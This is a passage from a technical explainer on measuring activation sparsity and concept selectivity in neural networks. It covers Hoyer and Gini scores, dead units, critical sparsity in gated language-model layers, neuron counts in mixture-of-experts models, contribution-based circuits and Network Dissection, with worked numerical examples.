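Hoyer's measure fails only the cloning criterion, because its score changes when a layer is copied. In the table the score drops from 0.74 to 0.57, but a layer of four units is an extreme case. The same proportions of strong, weak and silent units give 0.42 in a layer of 64 filters and 0.38 in a layer of 2,048. Hurley and Rickard call cloning an arguable criterion for some uses and point out that both measures satisfy all the criteria when the number of values is fixed. Either measure therefore works for comparing one layer before and after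 training. The Gini index is better for comparing a narrow early layer with a wide late one, though Hoyer's measure can be used if the effect of width is taken into account.

One can also fix the problem directly. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective*, propose the PQ Index, which they developed for weights but which works on any list:

I = 1 − n^(1/q − 1/p) · ‖r‖ₚ / ‖r‖_q

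where ‖r‖ₚ means (Σ|rᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), and p is smaller than q. With p = 1 and q = 2 this is simply 1 − √a, or 0.37 for (3, 1, 0, 0) and also for its copy. The index meets all six criteria. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that a similar form had appeared in 2005 and that Hurley and Rickard's 2009 paper already contained a proof for it, so the Gini index is alone only among the 15 measures in the earlier version. Because 1 − a always puts lists in the same order as 1 − √a, the unnormalised Treves–Rolls score meets the six criteria too.

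Because the PQ Index passes the cloning test, its maximum has to depend on the number of units. The maximum is 0.5 for four units and approaches 1 only in very wide layers. If a list with a single active unit scored 1 at every length, (1, 0) would score 1, and so would its copy (1, 0, 1, 0). But (1, 0, 0, 0) would also score 1, and it must score higher than (1, 0, 1, 0) because it is sparser.

The scaling criterion is more debatable for networks than for wealth. It treats the activations (0.003, 0.001, 0, 0) as exactly as sparse as (3, 1, 0, 0), although the smaller activations may have almost no effect on the next layer. A scale-free score describes only how activity is distributed across a layer's units, so one also needs the average activation to know how active the layer is.

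### Population and lifetime sparseness

Any of these formulas can measure population sparseness, along the rows of the activation table, or lifetime sparseness, down its columns. Here are two layers with four filters each, responding to the same four images:

| Image | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
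| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In both layers, 75% of the values are zero and each image activates one filter. The population scores are therefore the same in both layers, with a Hoyer score of 1 and a Gini score of 0.75 for every image. The lifetime scores differ between the layers. Each filter in layer B responds to one image in four, so its Hoyer score is again 1. In layer A, filter A1 responds equally to every image and has a Hoyer score of 0, while the score is undefined for the other three filters because they never respond.

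One common lifetime score is the share of zeros in each column, averaged over the columns. It is 0.75 for both layers, even though the individual columns' shares are 0, 1, 1 and 1 in layer A and 0.75 each in layer B.

Neuroscientists treated lifetime and population sparseness as interchangeable for some time. *Statistics of visual responses in primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli* (Lehky, Kiani and colleagues, 2011) credits Willmore and Tolhurst (2001) with pointing out that the two need to be distinguished. Willmore and Tolhurst compared several ways of encoding natural images and found that lifetime kurtosis was uncorrelated with population sparseness. Edge-like filters had high lifetime kurtosis but rather low population sparseness. Surprisingly, principal components had the highest population sparseness.

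Lehky and colleagues used an unusually large dataset, the responses of 674 cells in monkeys' visual cortex to 806 photographs of objects. They calculated kurtosis for each cell across the photographs (single-cell sparseness) and for each photograph across the cells (population sparseness). Population sparseness was higher, mainly because some cells had a much wider range of responses than others. Both values depended on how much of the data they used.

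The same thing can easily happen in a network. If four filters each give either 1 or 2, and their activations on one image are (1, 2, 1, 2), the Hoyer score of this row is 0.10. Multiplying the last filter's activations by ten on every image changes the row to (1, 2, 1, 20) and raises its score to 0.81, but doesn't change any filter's lifetime score. In a ReLU network, multiplying a filter's weights and bias by ten and dividing the next layer's weights for that filter by ten has this effect without changing what the network computes. Population scores that depend on activation strength therefore depend partly on how the network divides its scale between layers. Dividing each filter's activations by their average or standard deviation before scoring the rows removes the problem.

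The direction also affects what a sparsity constraint does. Hoyer used the measure to constrain a method that describes images as sums of learned parts. He constrained each part's activity across all the images, which makes it a lifetime constraint. Requiring a score of 0.8 on one set of face photographs produced parts that looked like whole faces, while requiring 0.85 on natural scenes produced edges and lines. A unit with a high lifetime score can therefore represent something small or nearly everything in the picture.

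### Choices that change the score

The measured sparsity of a convolutional layer depends on what counts as an activation. For example, a layer might have four filters whose feature maps have eight positions each. The first map has a single 8 and seven zeros, and the other three have a 1 at every position. Averaging each map gives (1, 1, 1, 1), which has a Hoyer score of 0, but taking each map's maximum gives (8, 1, 1, 1), which has a score of 0.66. The share of zeros also depends on this choice. It is 0 over filters, because no filter is silent, but 22% over positions, because 7 of the 32 are zero.

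Park, Zhang and Choe (2025), in *Incorporating Visual Cortical Lateral Connection Properties into CNN*, counted the zeros and calculated the kurtosis of the values in each image's feature maps. They found that when they fed a layer's output back into the layer several times, activity became sparser, the background darker and the foreground brighter. The layer had only eight filters, so these scores mostly reflect how activity is spread over the image and don't show that fewer filters responded.

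The score also depends on whether the values are taken before or after the activation function. Suppose the sums going into a ReLU are (3, 1, −2, −2). The ReLU turns them into (3, 1, 0, 0), which raises the Hoyer score from 0.11 to 0.74. The Treves–Rolls formula isn't valid for the values before the ReLU, because it is meant for firing rates, which can't be negative. Those values add up to zero, so a = 0 and the normalised score is 1.33, above the intended maximum of 1. The same caution applies to the smooth activation functions in newer networks, whose outputs can be slightly below zero.

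Kasioumis and colleagues measure activations after both the ReLU and max-pooling, a step that keeps only the largest value in each small block of a feature map. Pooling removes zeros. For example, the map 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 has seven zeros out of eight values, but pooling it in pairs gives 0 0 1 0, which has three zeros out of four.

Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013) note in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* that raising the threshold for activity is enough to raise the sparsity score. A threshold that adapts to the layer avoids the dependence on scale but can hide dense activity. Kasioumis and colleagues, who converted activations to on-or-off values to extract rules from a network, counted a filter as active if it exceeded the mean by more than one standard deviation. By a standard inequality in statistics, at most half of any set of numbers can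 exceed their mean by that much. The activations (9, 10, 11, 14) have a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 1.9, so only the 14 counts as active, and the layer is scored as 75% inactive even though every filter responds strongly. Critical sparsity instead bases the cut-off on the model's performance.

The dataset has the largest effect on lifetime scores. If a filter responds equally to every image of a dog and to nothing else, its Gini index equals the fraction of images on which it is inactive. The index is therefore 0.5 if half the images show dogs and 0.99 if one in a hundred does. This makes lifetime scores from different datasets hard to compare, and even within one dataset, a low score may only mean that the concept the filter responds to is common.

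Whether training makes a layer sparser depends partly on how sparse the layer was before training. Zylberberg and DeWeese trained the same model of the visual cortex from two starting points, which differed in how easily the model's neurons fired. Sparseness fell during training in one run and rose in the other, but both runs ended with similar sparseness and similar edge-like filters. Zylberberg and DeWeese distinguish the relative question of whether sparseness increased from the absolute question of whether the final network is sparse.

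### Dead units

A dead unit doesn't respond to any input in the dataset. Neuroscientists rarely have to deal with silent cells, because an electrode can't find them. Lehky and colleagues say their method would have missed cells that had no background activity and responded to none of the images. For a network, the table has a column for every unit, including dead ones.

Dead units raise the share of zeros, but they make the other formulas divide zero by zero. Diao and colleagues explain that there is no natural answer in this case, because an all-zero list is sparse if one counts the elements that matter but dense if one measures how evenly the activity is spread. Researchers therefore have to choose a convention, and their choice can determine the result. In layer A above, three of the four filters are dead. The average lifetime Hoyer score is 0 if one leaves them out and 0.75 if one gives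 each of them a score of 1.

Whether a unit is dead also depends on the data. A filter that detects traffic lights, for example, looks dead on a dataset of dogs. Anyone reporting a lifetime score should at least give the share of dead units alongside it and explain how the score counts them.

### Several measures together

Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, shows how much this can matter. Leon trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons on two small classification tasks, and switched various brain-inspired mechanisms on and off to see whether they helped the networks to generalise sooner. In the parity task, the input is a list of 40 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the first three. In the XOR task, the inputs form four clusters in a space with 40,000 dimensions, two for each class. These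 are the scores for one configuration on each task, averaged over 20 runs:

| Score | Parity | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime sparsity (share of inputs on which a neuron is inactive, averaged over neurons) | 0.863 | 0.836 |
| Hoyer, per input | 0.999 | 0.829 |
| Hoyer, per neuron | 0.855 | 0.747 |
| Share of dead neurons | 0.833 | 0.000 |
| Overlap of active neurons between inputs from different groups | 0.932 | 0.165 |

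The fourth row is needed to interpret the first three, where the parity network looks sparser. Dead neurons account for 0.833 of the parity network's lifetime sparsity of 0.863. The remaining 0.030 comes from the 16.7% of neurons that are alive, so a living neuron is inactive on only about 18% of inputs on average. In the XOR network, where every neuron is alive, the average neuron is inactive on 84% of inputs.

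The per-neuron Hoyer score has the same problem. Leon gives an all-zero list a score of 1, and the average covers all 1,000 neurons. With 83% of them dead, the average could reach 0.855 only if the dead neurons also scored 1. The living neurons alone average about 0.13, compared with 0.747 in the XOR network.

The first two rows differ for another reason. On a typical input, about 137 of the parity network's neurons are above the cutoff of 0.0001. If they were all equally active, the Hoyer score would be about 0.65. The score of 0.999 means that one neuron, or nearly one, produces almost all of the activity, and that most of the 137 are barely above the cutoff.

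The overlap score divides the number of neurons active on both of two inputs by the number active on at least one. For inputs from different classes, the parity network's score is 0.932, so the two inputs activate almost the same neurons, and the network is similar to layer A. The XOR network's score is 0.165, which makes it more like layer B. The tasks are different and Leon used a lower cutoff for XOR, so small differences between the columns mean little, but these are large. We can make this comparison only because Leon reports the share of dead neurons, which Kasioumis and colleagues don't include in their table of six sparsity scores.

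## How is sparsity measured when activations are almost never exactly zero?

Li and colleagues could measure the sparsity of T5-Base by counting zeros, because its feed-forward layers use a ReLU. In the gated layers of most current language models, almost no activations are exactly zero, even if a few neurons produce nearly all of a layer's output. Researchers therefore measure how many activations they can set to zero before the model gets noticeably worse.

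### The gated layer

The newer design is the gated linear unit (GLU). Szatkowski and colleagues write its output as

W_d(W_u x ⊙ σ(W_g x))

where ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, and W_u, W_g and W_d are tables of weights. The calculation passes through four vectors, starting with the input x, which represents the token. Multiplying x by W_u gives the up-projection. Multiplying x by W_g and applying a smooth function σ gives the gate. The entry-by-entry product of the up-projection and the gate is the intermediate vector, which holds the neurons' activations. Finally, W_d turns the intermediate vector into the layer's output. In Gemma3-27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, x has 5,376 entries and the other three vectors have 21,504 each, one per neuron.

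The function σ is usually SiLU or the similar GELU. SiLU multiplies a number z by 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a factor that is close to 1 when z is large and positive and close to 0 when z is large and negative. Here are four imaginary neurons, first with a ReLU and then with SiLU:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum going into σ | 3 | 1 | −2 | −5 |
| Up-projection | 2 | −0.5 | 4 | 0.3 |
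| Gate with ReLU | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate with ReLU | 6 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate with SiLU | 2.86 | 0.73 | −0.24 | −0.03 |
| Intermediate with SiLU | 5.72 | −0.37 | −0.95 | −0.01 |

With a ReLU, half the intermediate values are zero. With SiLU none are, although neuron 4 is as good as silent.

The choice of vector also affects which neurons are removed first. Neuron 3 has a weaker gate than neuron 2, but its up-projection of 4 gives it a stronger intermediate value. Removing neurons with the weakest gates first would therefore drop neuron 3 before neuron 2, while going by intermediate values would drop neuron 2 first. Intermediate values can also be strongly negative, so the strength of an activation here means its absolute value.

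### Top-p and critical sparsity

Szatkowski and colleagues use the *top-p* rule, which keeps the smallest set of activations whose absolute values add up to at least a fraction p of the total and sets the rest to zero. The sparsity is the share of activations set to zero.

For example, the activations (5, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.5) add up to 10. At p = 0.9, the entries that stay must add up to at least 9. The 5 and the 3 add up to only 8, so the 1 has to stay as well. The other two of the five entries are dropped, so the sparsity is 40%. At p = 0.8, only the 5 and the 3 stay, and the sparsity is 60%.

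Since p is a fraction of the total, multiplying all the activations by ten doesn't change the result, which is an advantage over a fixed threshold. But the sparsity at a given p is hard to interpret by itself. Ten equal activations lose one entry at p = 0.9, so even a uniform layer counts as 10% sparse. A single extreme value can also distort the result. If the 5 in the example becomes 500, it makes up 99% of the total, and the rule at p = 0.9 removes the other four entries although they haven't changed. Language models have a few "massive activations" of this kind, and Szatkowski and colleagues attribute some unusually high readings in the gates of Gemma3-27B to them.

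They also tried two rules besides top-p on the smallest model of each family. Top-k keeps a fixed number of entries, and max-p keeps every entry that is at least a fraction p of the largest. Top-k and top-p gave very similar trade-offs between sparsity and accuracy, while max-p sometimes did worse. The choice of rule therefore seems to matter little, as long as the rule doesn't depend on the single largest value.

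Researchers find a model's critical sparsity by trying a range of values for p, using the same value in every layer, and recording the average sparsity and the model's accuracy for each. Under the 99% limit, a model that normally answers 70% of questions correctly must still answer at least 69.3% correctly.

Szatkowski and colleagues measured this for 13 pretrained models from the Gemma3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged over nine tests of knowledge, reading and common sense. These are the critical sparsities for Gemma3, in percent, when they removed entries from one vector at a time:

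| Model | Intermediate | Up-projection | Gate | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 50.2 | 33.0 | 22.8 | 28.5 |
| Gemma3-4B | 58.6 | 39.7 | 28.5 | 34.6 |
| Gemma3-12B | 69.5 | 42.0 | 42.1 | 43.0 |
| Gemma3-27B | 74.1 | 42.0 | 53.0 | 50.8 |

The intermediate vector tolerated the most removal in all 13 models. A likely reason is that an intermediate value is small if either of its two factors is small. The gate tolerated surprisingly little removal, given that its activation function is supposed to shrink values. In the smaller models it tolerated less than the input, which doesn't pass through any such function inside the layer.

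Larger models mostly tolerated more removal, but size isn't the only factor. The share of the intermediate vector that could be removed rose from 44.4% in Llama at 1 billion parameters to 51.9% at 8 billion. In Qwen2.5, it reached 71.2% at 3 billion, fell to 61.0% at 7 billion, and was 65.7% at 32 billion. Szatkowski and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the widths of the Qwen models don't grow in step with their size. Noise may also play a part, because the 1% limit is tight, equal to seven questions in a thousand for a model with 70% accuracy.

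Further training also affects how much sparsity a model tolerates. The version of Gemma3-27B trained to follow instructions tolerated 84.1% sparsity, ten percentage points more than the pretrained model with the same architecture. The task can matter even more. In LLaDA-8B, a language model that writes by gradually filling in masked text, critical sparsity for the intermediate vector was 83% on PIQA, which tests physical common sense, but 51% on WinoGrande, which tests what pronouns refer to. A critical sparsity therefore describes a model on a particular set of tasks, and an average over nine tests may not hold for a different test.

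These values are all well below the 97% of activations that are exactly zero in T5-Base. Removing a zero doesn't change the output, so T5-Base would have a critical sparsity of at least 97%. Szatkowski and colleagues describe their results as lower bounds, since a method tuned to each layer could probably remove more activations.

### Removing 92% of the expert neurons

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a much higher figure for a recent mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each layer of such a model contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

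If the loss were 2.0, a 2.9% rise would bring it to 2.058, and the typical probability of the correct next token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%. That is a modest decline, but critical sparsity uses a different limit, a 1% drop in performance on tests, so a model could stay within one limit and exceed the other.

The figure of 92.2% also depends on which neurons one counts. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the research group inneratom-ai (2026) points out that Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, but left untouched the layer's shared expert, which processes every token. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert, the share of active neurons kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%. This implies that the shared expert has roughly 500 neurons, since (320 + 500)/(4,096 + 500) is about 18%.

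That correction is slightly too strict, because the shared expert has weak neurons too. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed only 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9% rise. That is about 550 neurons per layer, not 320.

Counting the experts that the router didn't choose as inactive would instead raise the sparsity figure. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, another mixture-of-experts model, the router picks 8 of 128 experts for each token, so about 94% of the expert neurons are idle before anything is removed. Percentages from mixture-of-experts models are therefore easy to misread beside those from ordinary "dense" models, which use all their neurons for every token.

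Another problem is that the loss is an average over some body of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to the Goodfire work, testingthewaters (2026) notes that a major motive for interpretability is to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour in new situations. An average can hide damage in those situations. In the example above, the loss rises by 0.058. If all of that came from 1% of the tokens, the loss on those tokens would rise by 5.8, and the probability of the right answer would fall to about a three-hundredth of what it was. The 2.9% figure is consistent with this possibility. Critical sparsity differs greatly between tasks, which makes it more plausible that some inputs are affected much more than others.

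### A smaller share but a larger number

Tigges and colleagues tested one model. To see whether the result held more widely, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and 17 were dense.

In all four dense families, the share of neurons needed fell with size. In Gemma 3 it went from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which agrees with the trend in critical sparsity. But the number of neurons needed rose in every family:

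| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers of 21,504 neurons, or about 1.33 million in total, and 21.5% of that is about 286,000. That count is higher than in the smallest model because the total is 36 times as large, while the share fell by less than half.

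The same pattern appears in Szatkowski and colleagues' results, although they discuss only the share of values kept. At its critical sparsity, Gemma3-1B keeps 49.8% of its 180,000 intermediate values, or about 89,000. Gemma3-27B keeps only 25.9%, but that is about 345,000 values. Their tests and their limit on the damage differ from inneratom-ai's, so the increase probably isn't a quirk of inneratom-ai's experimental setup.

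The share matters for speed, because a computer can skip the calculations for neurons that a method removes. It also measures how concentrated a layer's activity is relative to its width. The number of neurons is more relevant to someone who wants to explain what the model did with one token. At ten seconds per neuron, 14,000 neurons would take about 39 hours to read, and the largest Gemma 3 model's 286,000 would take almost 800, even though that model is the sparser of the two by share.

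The number has its own weaknesses as a measure of readability. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is smaller for them in absolute terms and the test is somewhat stricter. Some of their extra neurons may also represent things that the small model doesn't represent at all, in which case the explanations would be longer because the model is more capable, not because its neurons are less clear. My calculation of reading time also assumes that every neuron takes equally long to understand.

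Useful connections can also be a small share of the total but large in number. A study in the online journal Transformer Circuits Thread examined "virtual weights", which describe how strongly one element of a network affects another through all the layers between them. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. But the helpful virtual weights still outnumbered the original model's parameters.

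### Strong activations and strong effects

Removing the weakest activations makes sense if they matter least, which seems to be true on average. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence on later layers when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. But a neuron can be strongly active and still have no effect on the output if later layers don't use it. It is therefore useful to measure the sparsity of *contributions*, meaning how much each unit changes the output.

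The simplest estimate of a unit's contribution to the output multiplies its activation by its gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the activation changes a little. Suppose four units have activations (3, 2, 2, 1) and gradients (1, 0, 0.1, 0). Their contributions are (3, 0, 0.2, 0). The Hoyer score is 0.11 for the activations and 0.94 for the contributions, so a layer with dense activations can have a very sparse effect on the output.

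The gradient at a single point can be misleading. Let the output be max(0, a − 1), where a is a unit's activation. At a = 3 the output is 2, and switching the unit off brings it to 0, so the true effect is 2. The gradient at a = 3 is 1, and multiplying it by the activation gives an estimate of 3. The Integrated Gradients method instead averages the gradient as a goes from 0 to 3. The gradient is 0 for the first third of that range and 1 for the rest, so the average is ⅔ and the estimate is 3 × ⅔ = 2.

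In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) used Integrated Gradients to calculate how much each filter in ResNet-50, a convolutional network, contributed to the top-scoring class for each of 50,000 photographs. They summed each filter's contributions over all positions in the feature map. At every layer they examined, the contributions had a higher Hoyer score than the activations, and the score rose with depth. Contributions were also sparser than activations in a vision transformer.

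The contributions could have been less sparse than the activations. A unit with zero activation contributes nothing, so contributions have at least as many zeros as activations, but they can still be more evenly spread. For example, if the activations are (3, 1, 0, 0) and the gradients for the two active units are 1 and 3, the contributions are (3, 3, 0, 0), and the Hoyer score falls from 0.74 to 0.59. In ResNet-50, the gradients evidently had the opposite effect and concentrated the contributions in a few filters.

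Part of the difference may come from summing each filter's contributions across the image. If a filter contributes +2 at one position and −2 at another, its total is 0, although it affects the output at both. Melander and colleagues found that in early layers, filters with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones, so much of their contribution could cancel out in the sum. This link was weaker in later layers.

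Melander and colleagues also tested whether the filters with large contributions matter. They used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of filters that contribute together, then switched off the top filters in the groups that best matched a class. Switching off 2% of the filters this way greatly reduced accuracy on black widow spiders and hardly affected other classes. Across classes, filters chosen by contribution were better targets than filters chosen by activation. This is direct evidence that measuring contributions reveals something that measuring activation strength misses, but it comes mainly from image networks, and they had not yet analysed language models in the same way.

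### How many neurons does one behaviour need?

A language model may need hundreds of thousands of neurons to predict general text, but far fewer for a single behaviour. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of neurons, or *circuit*, that lets Llama 3.1 8B make verbs agree with their subjects. After "The athlete that the managers like", for instance, the model should give "does" a higher score than "do". They measured performance on each sentence by the difference between the scores for the right and wrong verb forms.

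To find a circuit, they estimated each neuron's effect on that difference from 300 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether one noun was singular or plural. They kept the neurons with the largest effects, set all the others to their average activation, and tested the result on 40 new pairs. *Faithfulness* is the share of the original difference that remains when only the circuit works normally. *Completeness* is the share that remains when the circuit is set to its average and the rest works normally, so it should be close to 0 despite its name. If the difference in favor of the right verb is 4 points in the full model, 3.6 with the circuit alone and 0.2 without the circuit, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.05, assuming the difference is 0 when every neuron is at its average.

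About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both. That is less than 0.05% of the roughly 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each. The true fraction is even smaller, because Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately for each token in the sentence.

Arora and colleagues got this result only after changing two things from earlier work. Earlier studies had usually measured the output of the feed-forward layer, after the weights W_d, and found that circuits made of neurons were large. Arora and colleagues measured the intermediate vector instead, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller, probably because W_d mixes the neurons together. Suppose only one neuron is active, with an activation of 5, and its weights in W_d are 0.2, −0.4 and 0.6. The intermediate vector has one nonzero entry, but the output is (1, −2, 3), which has no zeros.

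They also replaced Integrated Gradients with RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear steps as if they were linear for the given sentence. This makes the gradients less noisy and takes one backward pass instead of ten. Circuits of neurons were somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder elements under Integrated Gradients, but no longer larger under RelP. A poor method ranks some useless neurons above useful ones, so a circuit must include more neurons to capture all the useful ones. Circuit size is therefore an upper estimate of how many neurons a behaviour needs, and a better method could reduce it further.

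The counts of 200 neurons and of 286,000 for Gemma 3 measure very different things. The agreement test measures only which of two verb forms the model prefers, while the loss covers every possible next token in ordinary text. The agreement test also keeps neurons outside the circuit at their average activation instead of setting them to zero. Because the test sentences follow fixed templates, those averages still carry much of what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The circuit therefore only has to supply the difference between singular and plural.

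Other behaviours may be less sparse. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, because the model recalls facts through several paths. A small set of neurons could therefore be enough to produce the right answer without being necessary for it, which is why completeness matters as well as faithfulness.

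Even a small circuit can be hard to read. When Arora and colleagues asked a version of Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas, their method returned 257 neurons. They hand-picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The connections between neurons make a circuit even harder to read. For subject-verb agreement, they started with the top 1,000 neurons and removed the weakest connections between them, but had to keep about 100,000 to hold faithfulness above 80%.

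## How is a single filter matched to a concept?

A sparsity score shows how few units respond to an input, but not what they respond to. To match a unit to a concept, researchers compare its activations with a record of which inputs show the concept. The easiest record to get is the set of class labels that comes with most image datasets. More demanding methods need outlines of objects in thousands of images, or a language model that predicts a unit's activity from a written description.

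### Class selectivity

The class selectivity index compares a unit's average activation on its strongest class with its average on all the others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted it from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the highest average activation for any class, and μ_rest is the average over the remaining classes. For a filter, each feature map is first averaged to a single number. The index is 0 if every class gives the same average and 1 if only one class activates the unit. A value of 0.5 means the strongest class gives three times the average of the rest, and 0.9 means 19 times.

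In the example with eight photographs of dogs and cars, unit D1 averages 8.5 on dogs and 4.5 on cars, so its index is 4/13, or 0.31. Unit S1 responds to only one dog and one car, averaging 2.25 on dogs and 2 on cars, so its index is 0.06. If the classes were "red" and "not red" instead, and only that dog and that car were red, S1 would average 8.5 and 0, and its index would be 1. The index measures a unit's selectivity only for the concepts used as classes.

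The index is also low for units whose concept covers several classes. Suppose five of ten classes are animals, and a filter has an activation of 10 on every animal and 0 on everything else. Its μ_max is 10 and its μ_rest is about 4.4, so it scores only 0.38 even though it detects animals perfectly. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), which uses the same index, notes that a unit with some information about many classes gets a low score. A filter that responds to only one dog photograph in ten still scores 1, the maximum, if it responds to nothing else.

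Published values are hard to compare for two reasons. First, the formula assumes that activations aren't negative, so it doesn't suit the gated layers of language models. For example, averages of 2 and −1 would give an index of 3. Second, *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) uses the name "class selectivity index" for a different score, based only on the labels of the images that activate a neuron most.

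Morcos and colleagues also tested whether selective units matter to the network by switching units off one at a time and measuring the damage. In a network that reads handwritten digits, selectivity and damage were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In a network that classifies small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective filters tended to matter less, though nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers. The results were similar with mutual information, which, unlike the selectivity index, counts a unit's information about several classes. The test is limited because switching off a single unit does little damage if another unit duplicates it. Even so, a high index isn't evidence that the network relies on the unit.

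### Comparing a filter's map with labelled pixels

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, treat each filter as if its task were to outline a concept in an image. Their dataset, Broden, has labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, and people or software have marked most of them pixel by pixel. The method has four steps:

1. Run every image through the network and record the filter's feature maps.
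2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the filter's values exceed, counting all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image and mark the pixels that reach the threshold.
4. Compare the marked pixels with the labelled pixels of each concept.

The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two regions divided by the area they cover together. If the filter marks 40 pixels, the concept covers 50, and 30 pixels are in both, together they cover 40 + 50 − 30 = 60 pixels. The IoU is then 30/60 = 0.5. Bau and colleagues add up the overlaps and the combined areas over the whole dataset before dividing. If a second image contains 60 pixels of the concept and the filter marks nothing there, the score drops to 30/(60 + 60) = 0.25.

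A filter counts as a detector if its IoU with some concept is above 0.04, and it gets the label of the concept with the highest IoU. The number of different labels in a layer is its number of *unique detectors*. For example, three filters labelled "dog", "dog" and "wheel" make two unique detectors. Varshneya and colleagues used this count to evaluate layers whose filters they had trained in groups, although additional filters for the same concept do not increase the count.

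A cut-off of 0.04 is low. If the filter's marked area is as large as the concept's, the two need to share only about 8% of each area. The cut-off is still well above chance, since two unrelated regions that each cover 0.5% of the pixels would have an IoU of about 0.0025. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

Network Dissection also used human raters to check its labels. Raters saw 15 images with a unit's most active patches highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of the patches. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden has few words for the simple patterns that early filters detect. The method's labels are therefore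 more trustworthy in late layers than in early ones.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether it makes sense to label individual filters. They replaced a layer's 256 filters with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation that the next layer could undo exactly. The network's output could therefore stay the same, but the number of unique detectors fell by 80%. Single filters are evidently much closer to nameable concepts than arbitrary combinations are. The number of unique detectors also depends on the layer's width. A version with 768 filters had more of them than the 256-filter version at similar accuracy, so comparing a narrow layer with a wide one can be misleading.

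The fixed threshold marks about 0.5% of positions for every filter, whether the filter responds to almost every image or to very few, so the method discards differences in lifetime sparseness. It also restricts which concepts can match. If a filter's marks cover exactly 0.5% of the pixels, only concepts that cover between 0.02% and 12.5% of the pixels can pass the IoU cut-off. A concept that covers 20% fails even if it contains all the marks, because the IoU is 0.5/20 = 0.025. One that covers only 0.01% fails even if the marks include all of it, because the IoU is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The real limits differ somewhat, because Bau and colleagues count only images that have labels of the relevant kind.

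The threshold also discards all but the strongest activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) found that lowering the threshold changes the kinds of labels that filters receive. Instead of keeping only the strongest activations, they sort all of a filter's nonzero activations into clusters by strength and look for the best label for each cluster. These labels can be formulas, such as "dog OR cat", which have a higher IoU than single concepts, partly because longer formulas raise the IoU artificially.

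Even a high IoU doesn't show which part of the scene the filter responds to. A filter that matches "plane" might depend on the sky around the plane. As one check, La Rosa and colleagues propose hiding everything in the image except the labelled concept and seeing whether the filter's activations stay the same.

Network Dissection also can't find a concept that Broden doesn't contain. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) use a method that doesn't need a list of concepts. They take the five images that activate a unit most and use another network to measure how similar the images look. When people had to guess which of two images activates a unit strongly, this similarity score predicted their choices moderately well for early layers. People guessed less accurately when the images activated the unit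 less strongly. The score shows whether a unit's top images have something in common, but a person still has to work out what it is.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

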